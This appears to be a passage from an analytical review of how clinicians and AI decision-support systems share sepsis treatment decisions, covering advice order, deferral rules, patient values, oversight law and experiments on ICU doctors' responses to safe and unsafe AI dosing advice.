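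*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the machine assess a case before the physician with having it do so afterwards. Seventy American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The machine, a customised version of GPT-4, went first for 27 physicians and second for 43. It gave its own diagnoses and next steps, then produced a table that set them beside the physician's, marked where they agreed and criticised each diagnosis.

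Physicians averaged 85% when the machine went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores. The three-point gap between the two orders was not significant either, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a doctor would act on, the machine-first group scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026).

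The 75% figure comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the machine's opinion, so some of their improvement might reflect a second look at the case. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, but the advice also did some harm, with scores falling in 12.

GPT-4's second opinion was not fully independent of the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 went first. Everett and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 anchored on the physician's input. A hospital could prevent this by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

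Everett and colleagues also suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes first. In their trial, graders marked the answers against an expert scoring guide and GPT-4 was usually right, so persuasive advice would have raised scores. No such guide exists for choosing between the two sepsis treatments, because the better choice depends on the patient. If the software assumes a *u* of 1, persuasive advice would move doctors towards the intensive treatment for patients who would not want it. It may make sense for the machine to go first on a diagnosis and the clinician on a treatment that depends on the patient's values, though the trial did not test this.

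### Averaging two opinions

A hospital could also collect both opinions separately and combine them by a formula. Suppose the clinician estimates the risk of sepsis at 25% and the machine estimates it at 5%. The average is 15%, so a doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% would treat. Averaging helps when the two make different mistakes, because an overestimate by one can offset an underestimate by the other. It helps much less if both relied on the same faulty blood test.

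There is some evidence that models benefit from clinicians' opinions. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a trade-press article, describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which pooled input from physicians improved how generative models ranked possible diagnoses in complex cases.

Averaging probabilities leaves the clinician and patient free to choose the threshold, but averaging recommendations mixes the software's built-in values with the patient's. Suppose the software has a built-in *u* of 1 and the patient's own *u* is 0.6. The average is 0.8, just above the switch point of 0.79, so the formula selects the intensive treatment. By her own values, this lowers her expected utility by about 0.04. Nobody thought 0.8 was the right value, and she had no reason to compromise with the software's default.

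Averaging doses is risky for a similar reason. If a doctor wants to give 500 ml of fluid because she thinks the patient is dehydrated, and the software recommends none because his lungs are filling with fluid, 250 ml may suit neither diagnosis. Whoever writes the averaging formula decides how much weight the software's recommendation gets, and the doctor can correct the result only if the hospital lets her override it.

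### Deferral

Under a deferral rule, the machine answers some cases by itself and passes the rest to the clinician. It should pass a case on when its own expected loss is higher than the clinician's expected loss plus the burden of asking her.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient has sepsis, *M* the cost of missing it, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *A* the cost of asking. The machine can treat, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, or not treat, at an expected cost of *pM*, and it picks the cheaper option. The clinician misses some cases and raises some false alarms, so her expected cost is:

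*p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *F*

A clinician's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom she correctly identifies, and her specificity is the share of patients without it whom she correctly rules out. Suppose the risk of sepsis is 15%, her sensitivity is 0.9 and her specificity is 0.8. The loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for asking her.

If a miss has a loss of 9, treating without asking the clinician has an expected loss of 0.85, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. The clinician's expected loss is 0.15 × 0.1 × 9 + 0.85 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.305, or 0.505 once the loss from asking is included. This is less than 0.85, so the machine should defer. If a miss has a loss of only 2, the machine's best choice is not to treat, with an expected loss of 0.30. Asking the clinician now has an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, so the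 machine should answer.

| Cost of a miss | Treat without asking | Withhold without asking | Ask the clinician | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.505 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Withhold without asking |

Neither the machine's accuracy nor the clinician's changes between the two rows, so which patients the machine refers depends on values as well as accuracy. When a miss has a weight of 9, the machine refers patients whose risk is between about 5% and 35%. When a miss has a weight of 2, it refers those between 20% and 60%. A patient at 10% risk would see a doctor only under the first set of values.

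Raising the penalty for a missed case can lead to fewer referrals. At a risk of 15%, the machine refers the patient to the clinician only if the penalty is between about 2.7 and 32. Above 32, it treats everyone without referral, because the clinician misses one case in ten and the penalty for those misses would be too high.

The penalty for asking the clinician is also partly a value judgement. It covers her time, the delay for this patient and the attention she takes away from others. In the example where a miss has a penalty of 9, a hospital that set the penalty for asking above 0.545 would stop referring patients at 15% risk. A manager could make that change to save staff time, and to anyone who saw only the referrals, the software would seem to have become more confident.

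The rule also requires an estimate of how well the clinician does on the cases the machine sends her, which may be harder than her usual ones. If her sensitivity fell to 0.7 and her specificity to 0.5 on these patients, the expected loss from asking her would be 1.03, and the machine should treat without asking. Her error rates reflect her values as well as her skill, because a doctor who fears missing sepsis will catch more cases and raise more false alarms.

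Whoever enters the costs sets the values. The clinician can correct them for the patients she sees, but not for those the machine handles alone. Suppose the developer sets the cost of a miss at 2, and a patient at 15% risk would have set it at 9. The machine withholds treatment, and no doctor looks at her case. To find such patients, a hospital would have to review a random sample of the cases the machine did not refer.

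Most deferral rules respond to uncertainty about facts, but uncertainty about values can matter just as much. The software may have excellent estimates of survival and disability under both sepsis treatments but no information about what the patient wants. If her *u* is probably between 0.7 and 0.9, the software should refer her case to the clinician, because that range includes the switch point. If her *u* is clearly below 0.7, there is less reason to refer her, because both ends of the plausible range favour the gentler treatment.

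Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, has proposed a version of deferral for X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that in his team's study of 227 radiologists, the AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another. Yet showing radiologists the model's output did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave it too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, while uncertain advice reduced their accuracy. Rajpurkar would therefore let the model read the cases it is confident about, leave the rest to clinicians, and show them its output only when they are unsure. Somebody would still have to set the confidence threshold, and the sepsis example suggests that it should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

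### Do combinations do better than either alone?

The radiologists' results are fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 comparisons from many fields, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

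Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The newer systems are much more capable, but people still lose some of the benefit when working with them.

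Human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI divided the labour, such as by handling different parts of the task. This fits the case for deferral. However, the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and studies that divided the labour may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

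These averages need care when applied to treatment decisions, because whether the AI alone did "better" depends on the measure of performance the experimenter chose. If the measure is 90-day survival, software that sends every patient to the intensive treatment will score higher than a doctor who asks patients what they want, even though the doctor might be making better decisions.

### Facts from the machine, values from the clinician

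One appealing way to divide the labour is for the machine to supply the facts and the clinician the values. According to *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support*, designers commonly take this approach and leave ethical considerations to the health professional. The approach follows decision analysis in separating probabilities from utilities. Developers can check a predicted probability against what happened to patients, but they cannot check a utility that way. A doctor can also talk to the patient or her family about what matters to her.

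The first difficulty is that somebody has to choose which facts the software shows. If it reports only that 62% of patients survive one sepsis treatment and 58% survive the other, a doctor who knows the patient's *u* cannot apply it, because she has no figures for disability. The developer assumed that survival is what counts, and this has already limited what the doctor can do.

The way information is presented also affects clinicians' choices. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* cites a 1982 experiment in which most physicians preferred surgery to radiation when they read that 90% of surgical patients survived, but only half did when they read that 10% died.

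Clinicians and patients also supply facts. A doctor may know that the patient's heart is too weak for the usual survival estimate to apply. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should be "fellow workers" in interpreting a machine's output, and that asking only for their preferences gives them too small a role. A woman whose blood pressure has always been low, for example, could correct software that reads it as a sign of shock.

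The decision should not usually rest on the clinician's values either. Doctors often misjudge what their patients want, so leaving value judgments to the clinician might only replace a developer's fixed assumption about disability with a doctor's.

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* adds two replies to the proposal. First, systems such as Watson for Oncology already rank treatments that trade length of life against comfort, and hospitals are unlikely to stop using such systems. Second, even a purely factual output has to meet certain standards, so its users need to know why it meets them. A survival estimate for a rare type of patient might rest on 12 past cases, and someone has to judge whether that is enough to display it.

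The proposal is still a good rule for designing software, provided it isn't used to restrict who may contribute what. If a system stores its probabilities and utilities separately, a doctor can correct the survival figure and a patient can change the utilities without either change affecting the other.

### When clinician and machine disagree

Separating facts from values also helps when the clinician and the machine reach different conclusions. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, distinguishes a system that has the facts wrong from one that has the facts right but evaluates them differently. It treats the second as the greater threat to a person's ownership of her decision, because she may end up promoting values she does not hold. Explanations can help her tell the two apart, but current methods have limits. A heat map, for example, shows which part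 of a scan affected the output, but she still has to judge whether that part should have mattered.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss an invented case. A 75-year-old man has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A well-validated system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but his experienced doctor would rather give none and watch him closely. Guidelines don't settle which is right, and the patient is worried about blood thinners because of earlier bad experiences.

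Other writers have proposed three general policies for when a doctor and a machine disagree. The doctor could defer to the machine, overrule it, or ask a second doctor. Pozzi and colleagues find each policy sometimes appropriate, but argue that the right response depends on the kind of disagreement. They add that both sides may be wrong, or each partly right.

Their argument is persuasive and can be taken further. Suppose the doctor and the system give different estimates of the patient's risk of bleeding. A second doctor or a closer look at the data could help, and deferring to the system might be sensible if it has a better record on that question. But if the estimates match and the system simply gives a bleed less weight than the patient does, deferring would impose the system's values on him. A second doctor could only add another opinion about his preferences, so the treating doctor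 should ask the patient.

### The debate over value-flexible systems

A doctor would have fewer such disagreements to resolve if the software used the patient's values from the start. McDougall, whose criticism of Watson for Oncology started this debate in 2019, calls such software "value-flexible". She objected to Watson's fixed ranking. She also worried that doctors and patients might mistake the top option for the correct answer, because nothing about Watson encouraged them to see that the ranking involved values.

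Designers already practised value-sensitive design, in which they identify the values at stake and build the technology around them. McDougall pointed out that this work mostly concerned values that a community shares. Medicine also needs software that gives different answers to people with different values. She cited an urban-planning simulation whose designers chose not to favour any stakeholder's values in advance. Each group could say what mattered to it and judge the plans on that basis. Similar software in medicine could improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors to ask about goals they often fail to discuss.

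In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci made three objections. The first is that Watson uses machine learning, and calling it "AI" makes it sound more threatening than it is. The second is that machine learning with large amounts of data is particularly well suited to personalising care, and better suited than overworked oncologists. The third is that Watson only gives advice, while the doctor and patient make the decision.

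The objection about terminology is weak, since a ranking by survival favours survival whatever the software is called. The point about personalisation is stronger, but it partly supports McDougall's case. She was asking for systems that take account of individual values, and the fact that machine learning could do this does not mean that Watson did.

The distinction between advice and decisions matters for responsibility, but advice can still sway the people who decide. Di Nucci notes that human doctors have always been able to pressure patients by how they present the options, and he hopes that algorithms will be more neutral.

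He ends by worrying that including the patient's point of view might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This would be a serious problem if software guessed a patient's *u* without saying so and displayed only a ranking. A doctor who saw the gentler treatment ranked first could not tell whether the evidence or the guess was the reason. But a system could show the survival and disability figures first, then state that the gentler treatment is better if *u* is below 0.79. The medical content would be the same for every patient, and each patient could see how her values affected the advice.

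McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had never predicted disaster and that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes try to make the dispute more precise using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy (roughly, being able to decide in the light of one's own values and sound beliefs) and practical autonomy (being able to act on the decision). They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. A patient could thus get a clear and balanced display from a system whose evidence leaves out the treatment she would want.

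They also proposed measuring the effect by value-congruence, a concept from research on patient decision aids. It is the extent to which the treatments patients receive match what they say matters to them. A researcher could ask patients about their values, randomly assign them to doctors using a fixed or a value-flexible ranking, and compare how often treatments match values in each group.

This would make much of the argument between McDougall and Di Nucci testable in a trial. But an overall average could mislead. If 80 of 100 patients have a *u* above 0.79, software that always recommends the intensive treatment would reach 80% congruence if everyone followed it, while recommending the wrong treatment to the other 20. Researchers should report the results for those 20 separately, since they are the patients McDougall worried about.

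Agreement with doctors is a poor substitute for such a trial. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which its recommendations matched those of hospital cancer teams between 23.2% and 95.83% of the time. Agreement was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease, where prolonging life often conflicts with comfort. It was also lower where hospitals had limited access to the recommended treatments, so differences in values are only one possible explanation for the disagreement.

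### Systems that discuss trade-offs

*Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* argues for value-aware software in intensive care on the grounds that having the final say does not guarantee autonomy. Some doctors resist a recommendation because it feels like an attempt to control them, and choose a worse treatment than they would have without it. Others go along with a default. In intensive care the usual default is active treatment, so a patient who does not want resuscitation has to arrange for an instruction in advance.

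Because any display influences the doctor, the paper defines autonomy as the ability to decide in ways that serve one's own goals, rather than as freedom from influence. Software would respect the doctor's autonomy if it helped her act on her professional values and the patient's personal ones. The paper suggests a conversational system that learns what matters in the case and presents the facts in a story, so that the doctor can combine them with her own judgements.

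For the sepsis patient, the software might ask whether she has ever talked about living with a disability. It could then explain that, out of 100 patients like her, the intensive treatment would save four more lives but leave about 19 more people severely disabled. It could ask the doctor which outcome matters more to this patient. The doctor, patient or relatives would set the values and could correct them at any point in the conversation.

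The developer would still choose which questions the system asks and which options it mentions. According to the paper, the software should also serve society's values as well as the patient's, but these conflict when there are too few beds. A conversation also takes time, which is a drawback when doctors are as overloaded as the paper describes. It would work better in a planned meeting with the family than in the first hour of septic shock.

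MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a lung cancer system, is an early example of software that sets out alternatives and the conditions for each. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its output for a 68-year-old who depended on oxygen and had a possible recurrence. The system ranked conservative radiotherapy first, kept a more intensive option open if tests showed that the patient's lungs could tolerate it, and gave palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback.

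Wang and colleagues asked 250 physicians from 98 institutions to write treatment strategies for such cases, some unaided, some with a reference tool that used the same knowledge base, and some with the system. The researchers scored each strategy from 0 to 100 by how fully it met requirements that 20 senior physicians had set for the case. The averages were 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the reference tool and 66.3 with the system, so more than half the gain came from access to the reference material. The largest improvement over unaided work was in describing alternative treatments and when to switch between them.

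The scores measure whether physicians wrote down what the panel considered necessary, so they reflect the panel's values. No patient judged the strategies, and only one of the study's 100 cases involved a recorded disagreement between clinicians. Several of the researchers work for the company that developed the system. The study suggests that software can get doctors to consider more options, but it did not test whether patients then receive treatment that suits their values.

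### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not explicitly require developers to disclose which outcomes a system weights most heavily, though a doctor can hardly interpret a treatment ranking without knowing this.

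These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act originally placed most medical-device software in the second category.

Another European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, is already in force. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* notes that it restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The regulation allows some exceptions, but a hospital would need to check that one applied before it let sepsis software withhold treatment from patients no clinician had seen.

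The US FDA's current guidance on decision support, issued in January 2026, includes a condition that clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice. This condition only helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device, and does not create a general duty of human oversight. A deferral system would count as a device because it replaces the clinician's judgement in every case it answers alone, so its developer would have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

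## How intensive-care doctors respond to treatment advice

Rules on human oversight assume that a clinician can recognise bad advice and will overrule it. Researchers have tested this by giving intensive-care doctors written cases or simulated patients with sepsis, showing them a machine's recommendation, and recording what they prescribe.

### Why sepsis doses make a useful test

Doctors who choose doses for sepsis have no later test to show whether they were right, as a biopsy may for a radiologist who reads a scan. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, explain that it is still unclear whether to give fluid freely and remove the excess later or to restrict it from the start. Doctors also disagree about how early to start vasopressors, and a patient with heart failure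 or kidney injury may tolerate less of either treatment.

Doctors with the same information therefore prescribe very different doses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, asked 19 doctors to treat the same simulated patients. Before they saw any advice, their fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml an hour. For comparison, the AI Clinician's highest fluid level begins at about 133 ml an hour.

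Because so few doses are obviously right, advice has plenty of room to change a decision, but researchers can't easily tell whether the change was an improvement. They have dealt with this by measuring only how far doses move, by using advice so extreme that most specialists would call it unsafe, or by asking a panel of experts to score every option.

### Weight of advice

The usual measure of how far a person moves towards advice is the weight of advice:

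Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 200 ml of fluid an hour, the software recommends 100, and she settles on 160. The weight she gives the advice is (160 − 200) / (100 − 200) = 0.4, so she has moved 40% of the way to the recommendation. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

If the doctor had planned 100 ml from the start, the formula would divide by zero, so it cannot measure the effect of advice that only reassures. An average weight can also mislead, because a mean of 0.4 could come from ten doctors who each moved 40% of the way towards the machine's dose, or from four who adopted it and six who ignored it. The weight also does not show whether the doctor was right to change her plan.

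The formula requires the clinician's initial answer, so it suits arrangements in which the clinician answers before seeing the machine's advice. When the advice comes first, researchers can instead compare doctors who saw it with doctors who treated the same patient without it. This comparison measures the average effect of the advice, but not how much it changed any one doctor's decision.

### Colleagues' doses, machine doses and explanations

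*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used this second method with 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. After four practice cases, each doctor used a computer to choose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 12 patients. The doctor saw only the medical data for some patients, and for others also saw either a plot of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommendations with an explanation.

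The table shows how far prescriptions moved from those of doctors who saw only the medical data. Vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml/hour) | Shift in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (*p* = 0.87) | 0.04 (*p* = 0.20) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.05 (*p* = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (*p* = 0.007) | 0.05 (*p* = 0.002) |

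These shifts are absolute values, so a move up and a move down both count as positive. Because doctors differ, some shift would appear even if the added information had no effect. That is why the 70 ml shift for other doctors' doses is not statistically significant, even though it looks large.

The plot showed a spread of doses, while the software gave a single number, and the two often pointed to different treatments. A doctor whose own dose already lay within the spread had little reason to change it, so the comparison doesn't show that doctors trust software more than their colleagues.

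The explanation made no measurable difference. It listed the five measurements on which the patient most resembled the typical patient in her group, which was one of the AI Clinician's 750 states. From this, a doctor might learn why the software had put the patient in that group, but not why the recommended dose would help her. Some doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. The result is therefore evidence against this basic kind of explanation, and a better one might still work.

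Doctors' opinions of the software were a poor predictor of how they responded to its advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations 2.2 and senior doctors rated it 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. Both groups thought they were fairly unlikely to use such a system, although its advice had just changed the doses they chose. A hospital that only surveyed its doctors could underestimate the software's influence.

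Doctors' prescriptions became more similar when the recommended dose was lower than doctors would normally give, but varied more when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors accepted the extra treatment and others refused it.

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they treated four patients, one without advice. The researchers selected cases in which the software disagreed with common practice. Clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with a chart of the measurements behind it. But they chose the treatment the software recommended about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation, compared with 33% without any advice.

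Half of the 24 clinicians accepted some parts of the software's advice and rejected others. One thought the recommended vasopressor dose was reasonable but preferred to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Seven never let the advice affect their decisions, and two accepted at least part of it every time. A study that recorded only whether doctors followed the advice would have missed most of this partial acceptance.

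### Stopping unsafe recommendations

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) moved the test to a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients. For each patient, the doctors made an assessment, chose doses for the next hour, saw the software's recommendation and chose again. The researchers then asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to start automatically.

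The researchers wrote the advice themselves rather than generating it with real software. They made it safe for four of each doctor's patients and unsafe for two. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose. In one case, the advice was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts doctors who asked a senior colleague for help. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 36% of trials after safe advice, so the comparable figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both stopped the treatment and asked for help.

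The doctors could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, but the researchers had made this fairly easy. In a pilot with other doctors, 93% of the ratings matched the safe and unsafe labels. Participants had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the software on new patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses could overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. Even so, about 13 of the 76 unsafe treatments would have gone ahead if nobody else had intervened.

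Advice can also influence doctors without fully persuading them. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but vasopressor doses moved by 0.08 on average after unsafe advice and only 0.01 after safe advice. This can happen when unsafe advice is further from the doctor's plan. A hypothetical doctor who gives every recommendation a weight of 0.2 would change her dose by 0.01 if the advice were 0.05 away from her plan, and by 0.08 if it were 0.4 away, even though she largely rejects the more extreme advice.

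The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion. In one scenario, unsafe advice shifted vasopressor doses for the group as a whole, but no shift was apparent among doctors who had not asked for help. Junior doctors asked for help in 70% of trials and senior doctors in 28%. A senior colleague may catch some of the mistakes, so the software could be more dangerous at night, when nobody is available to ask.

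A colleague can also persuade a doctor to accept unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the treatment. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation then let it go ahead. Two doctors are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen, but on a real ward the nurse, the family and other doctors may all have a view on the software's advice.

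### Where the doctors looked

The doctors also wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The screen with the advice drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe, about 37% more than the 704 when it was safe.

The screen also showed four explanations: how much higher the software rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, the dose's predicted effect on the risk of death, which measurements had mattered most, and which past patients had most influenced the recommendation. Doctors did not look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was unsafe, with the average explanation drawing 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often. These results do not support the common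 hope that a doctor who sees a strange recommendation will read the explanation, find the flaw and reject the advice.

This is weak evidence against explanations. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also showed the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed what was wrong with the unsafe dose. The doctors had just examined the patient, and many may have recognised an extreme dose without an explanation.

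The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how long they looked at it. Time spent looking is an imperfect measure too, because a doctor may stare at an explanation that confuses her.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

Real software makes subtler mistakes than recommending a huge overdose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a working model that finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's policy scored better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but it had no advantage in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

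The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases based on real patients. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They expected the less prescriptive formats to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning.

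Each physician treated one randomly chosen case without advice, but there was no separate group that worked entirely without it. Five experienced intensive-care doctors scored every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the software's advice. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that case. Each case had between one and four optimal treatments, and in some cases the highest score was only 5.

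| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% does not show that the advice helped. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, so most of the gap exists because they were better than the software on these cases. The remaining nine points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077), and neither of the other formats differed significantly from no advice.

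Physicians who saw one recommendation made optimal decisions significantly more often than those who saw options to avoid (*p* = 0.002). The evidence was weaker in Sivaraman and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scores (*p* = 0.049). Neither analysis supports the hope that vaguer advice leads to better decisions. Several physicians found conflicting options frustrating, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid commented that they would rather know what to do.

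Physicians shown the single recommendation moved towards it even when they did not adopt it. They chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when unaided. When the advice was poor, they also seemed more likely to choose a neighbouring treatment, one step away on either fluid or vasopressors. The share doing so rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this rise was not significant on its own. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, partly because more physicians adopted the recommendation.

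In one case, a 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw the recommended treatment were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if the fluid failed. The software could not have suggested this plan because its list of treatments included no conditional plans. The advice may have prompted physicians to reconsider and find a better treatment.

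Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that physicians corrected weak advice by reconsidering the patient. This is plausible, and some participants described doing so. But the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and there were only six cases. If the best treatment was close to the software's poor suggestion, any tendency to shift towards the suggestion would lead some physicians to choose the best treatment, whether or not they had reasoned well. A test with many more cases, including some in which the best treatment lay in the opposite direction from the suggestion, could distinguish between the two explanations.

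### What a rejection can mean

All three experiments show that advice can change treatment without the doctor fully accepting it. The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival. If its advice moves a doctor's dose partway toward the recommended one, that goal has partly shaped the treatment, even though the doctor made the final decision and may never have considered the goal.

The experiments show much less about the doctors' own values, because the researchers would record the same answer whatever a doctor's reason for stopping a recommendation. Doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some may have misread the chart. Others may have disagreed with the software about the facts, for example by thinking that the patient's heart was too weak for the recommended fluid. Others may have agreed with the software about every risk but given more weight to keeping the patient off a ventilator,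 which is a difference in values. Some may have objected to a machine giving drugs automatically.

Festor and colleagues point out that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer, so someone could challenge their "safe" labels. The labels therefore don't establish which doctors were wrong. An unusual dose might even suit a particular patient better than the average dose. The expert scores in the American experiment have a similar limitation. The panel rated how likely each treatment was to "help the patient", which could mean surviving, avoiding disability or getting home sooner.

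The patient's wishes appeared in only one of the six American cases. Mr Patel, a 51-year-old with pancreatic cancer that had spread to his liver, did not want resuscitation or a breathing tube, but otherwise wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home and spend time with his family. The software still ranked treatments by deaths in hospital. A treatment that kept him in hospital for weeks and let him leave only days before he died would have counted as a success, though he might well have disagreed. When the researchers asked for comments at the end, three physicians said they wanted the software to account for goals other than survival. Others may have agreed without thinking to mention it.

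The choice between fluid and vasopressors may also reveal little about differences in doctors' values. Two doctors who both want the patient to survive can disagree about it because they expect different effects, and the evidence does not settle which of them is right. Their values are more likely to matter when one option offers a better chance of survival and another a better chance of full recovery, as with the intensive and gentler sepsis treatments. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how much advice changes doctors' decisions than of what doctors care about.

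### A design that could separate the reasons

A new experiment could use those two treatments with the same survival (62% and 58%) and disability rates. The software would optimize only for survival, so it would always recommend the intensive treatment.

Before seeing the advice, each doctor would read a case, estimate the chances of survival and disability under each treatment, and choose one. She would also say how she thinks the patient values life with severe disability. The researchers would randomly vary what the patient had said about such a life, so that the patient's *u* was clearly 0.5 in some versions and 0.95 in others. The doctor would then see the recommendation and choose again.

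If the doctor rejects the intensive treatment, the researchers could calculate each treatment's expected utility from her own estimates and the patient's *u*. In the table, she accepts the figures for the gentler treatment but expects half of the survivors of the intensive one to be disabled.

| Her estimate of survival with intensive treatment | Patient's *u* | Intensive | Gentler | Likely reason for rejecting the intensive treatment |
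|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.522 | The patient's values |
| 55% | 0.95 | 0.536 | 0.574 | Her belief about survival |
| 62% | 0.95 | 0.605 | 0.574 | An error, or values other than the patient's |

A doctor who expected 55% survival for a patient with a *u* of 0.5 would have reason to reject the advice both because of that estimate and because of the patient's values, and the researchers could not tell which mattered. To find out, they could tell a randomly chosen half of the doctors to take the published percentages as correct for this patient. Rejections based on the doctors' own estimates should become less common in that group, while those based on the patient's values should remain and depend on what she said.

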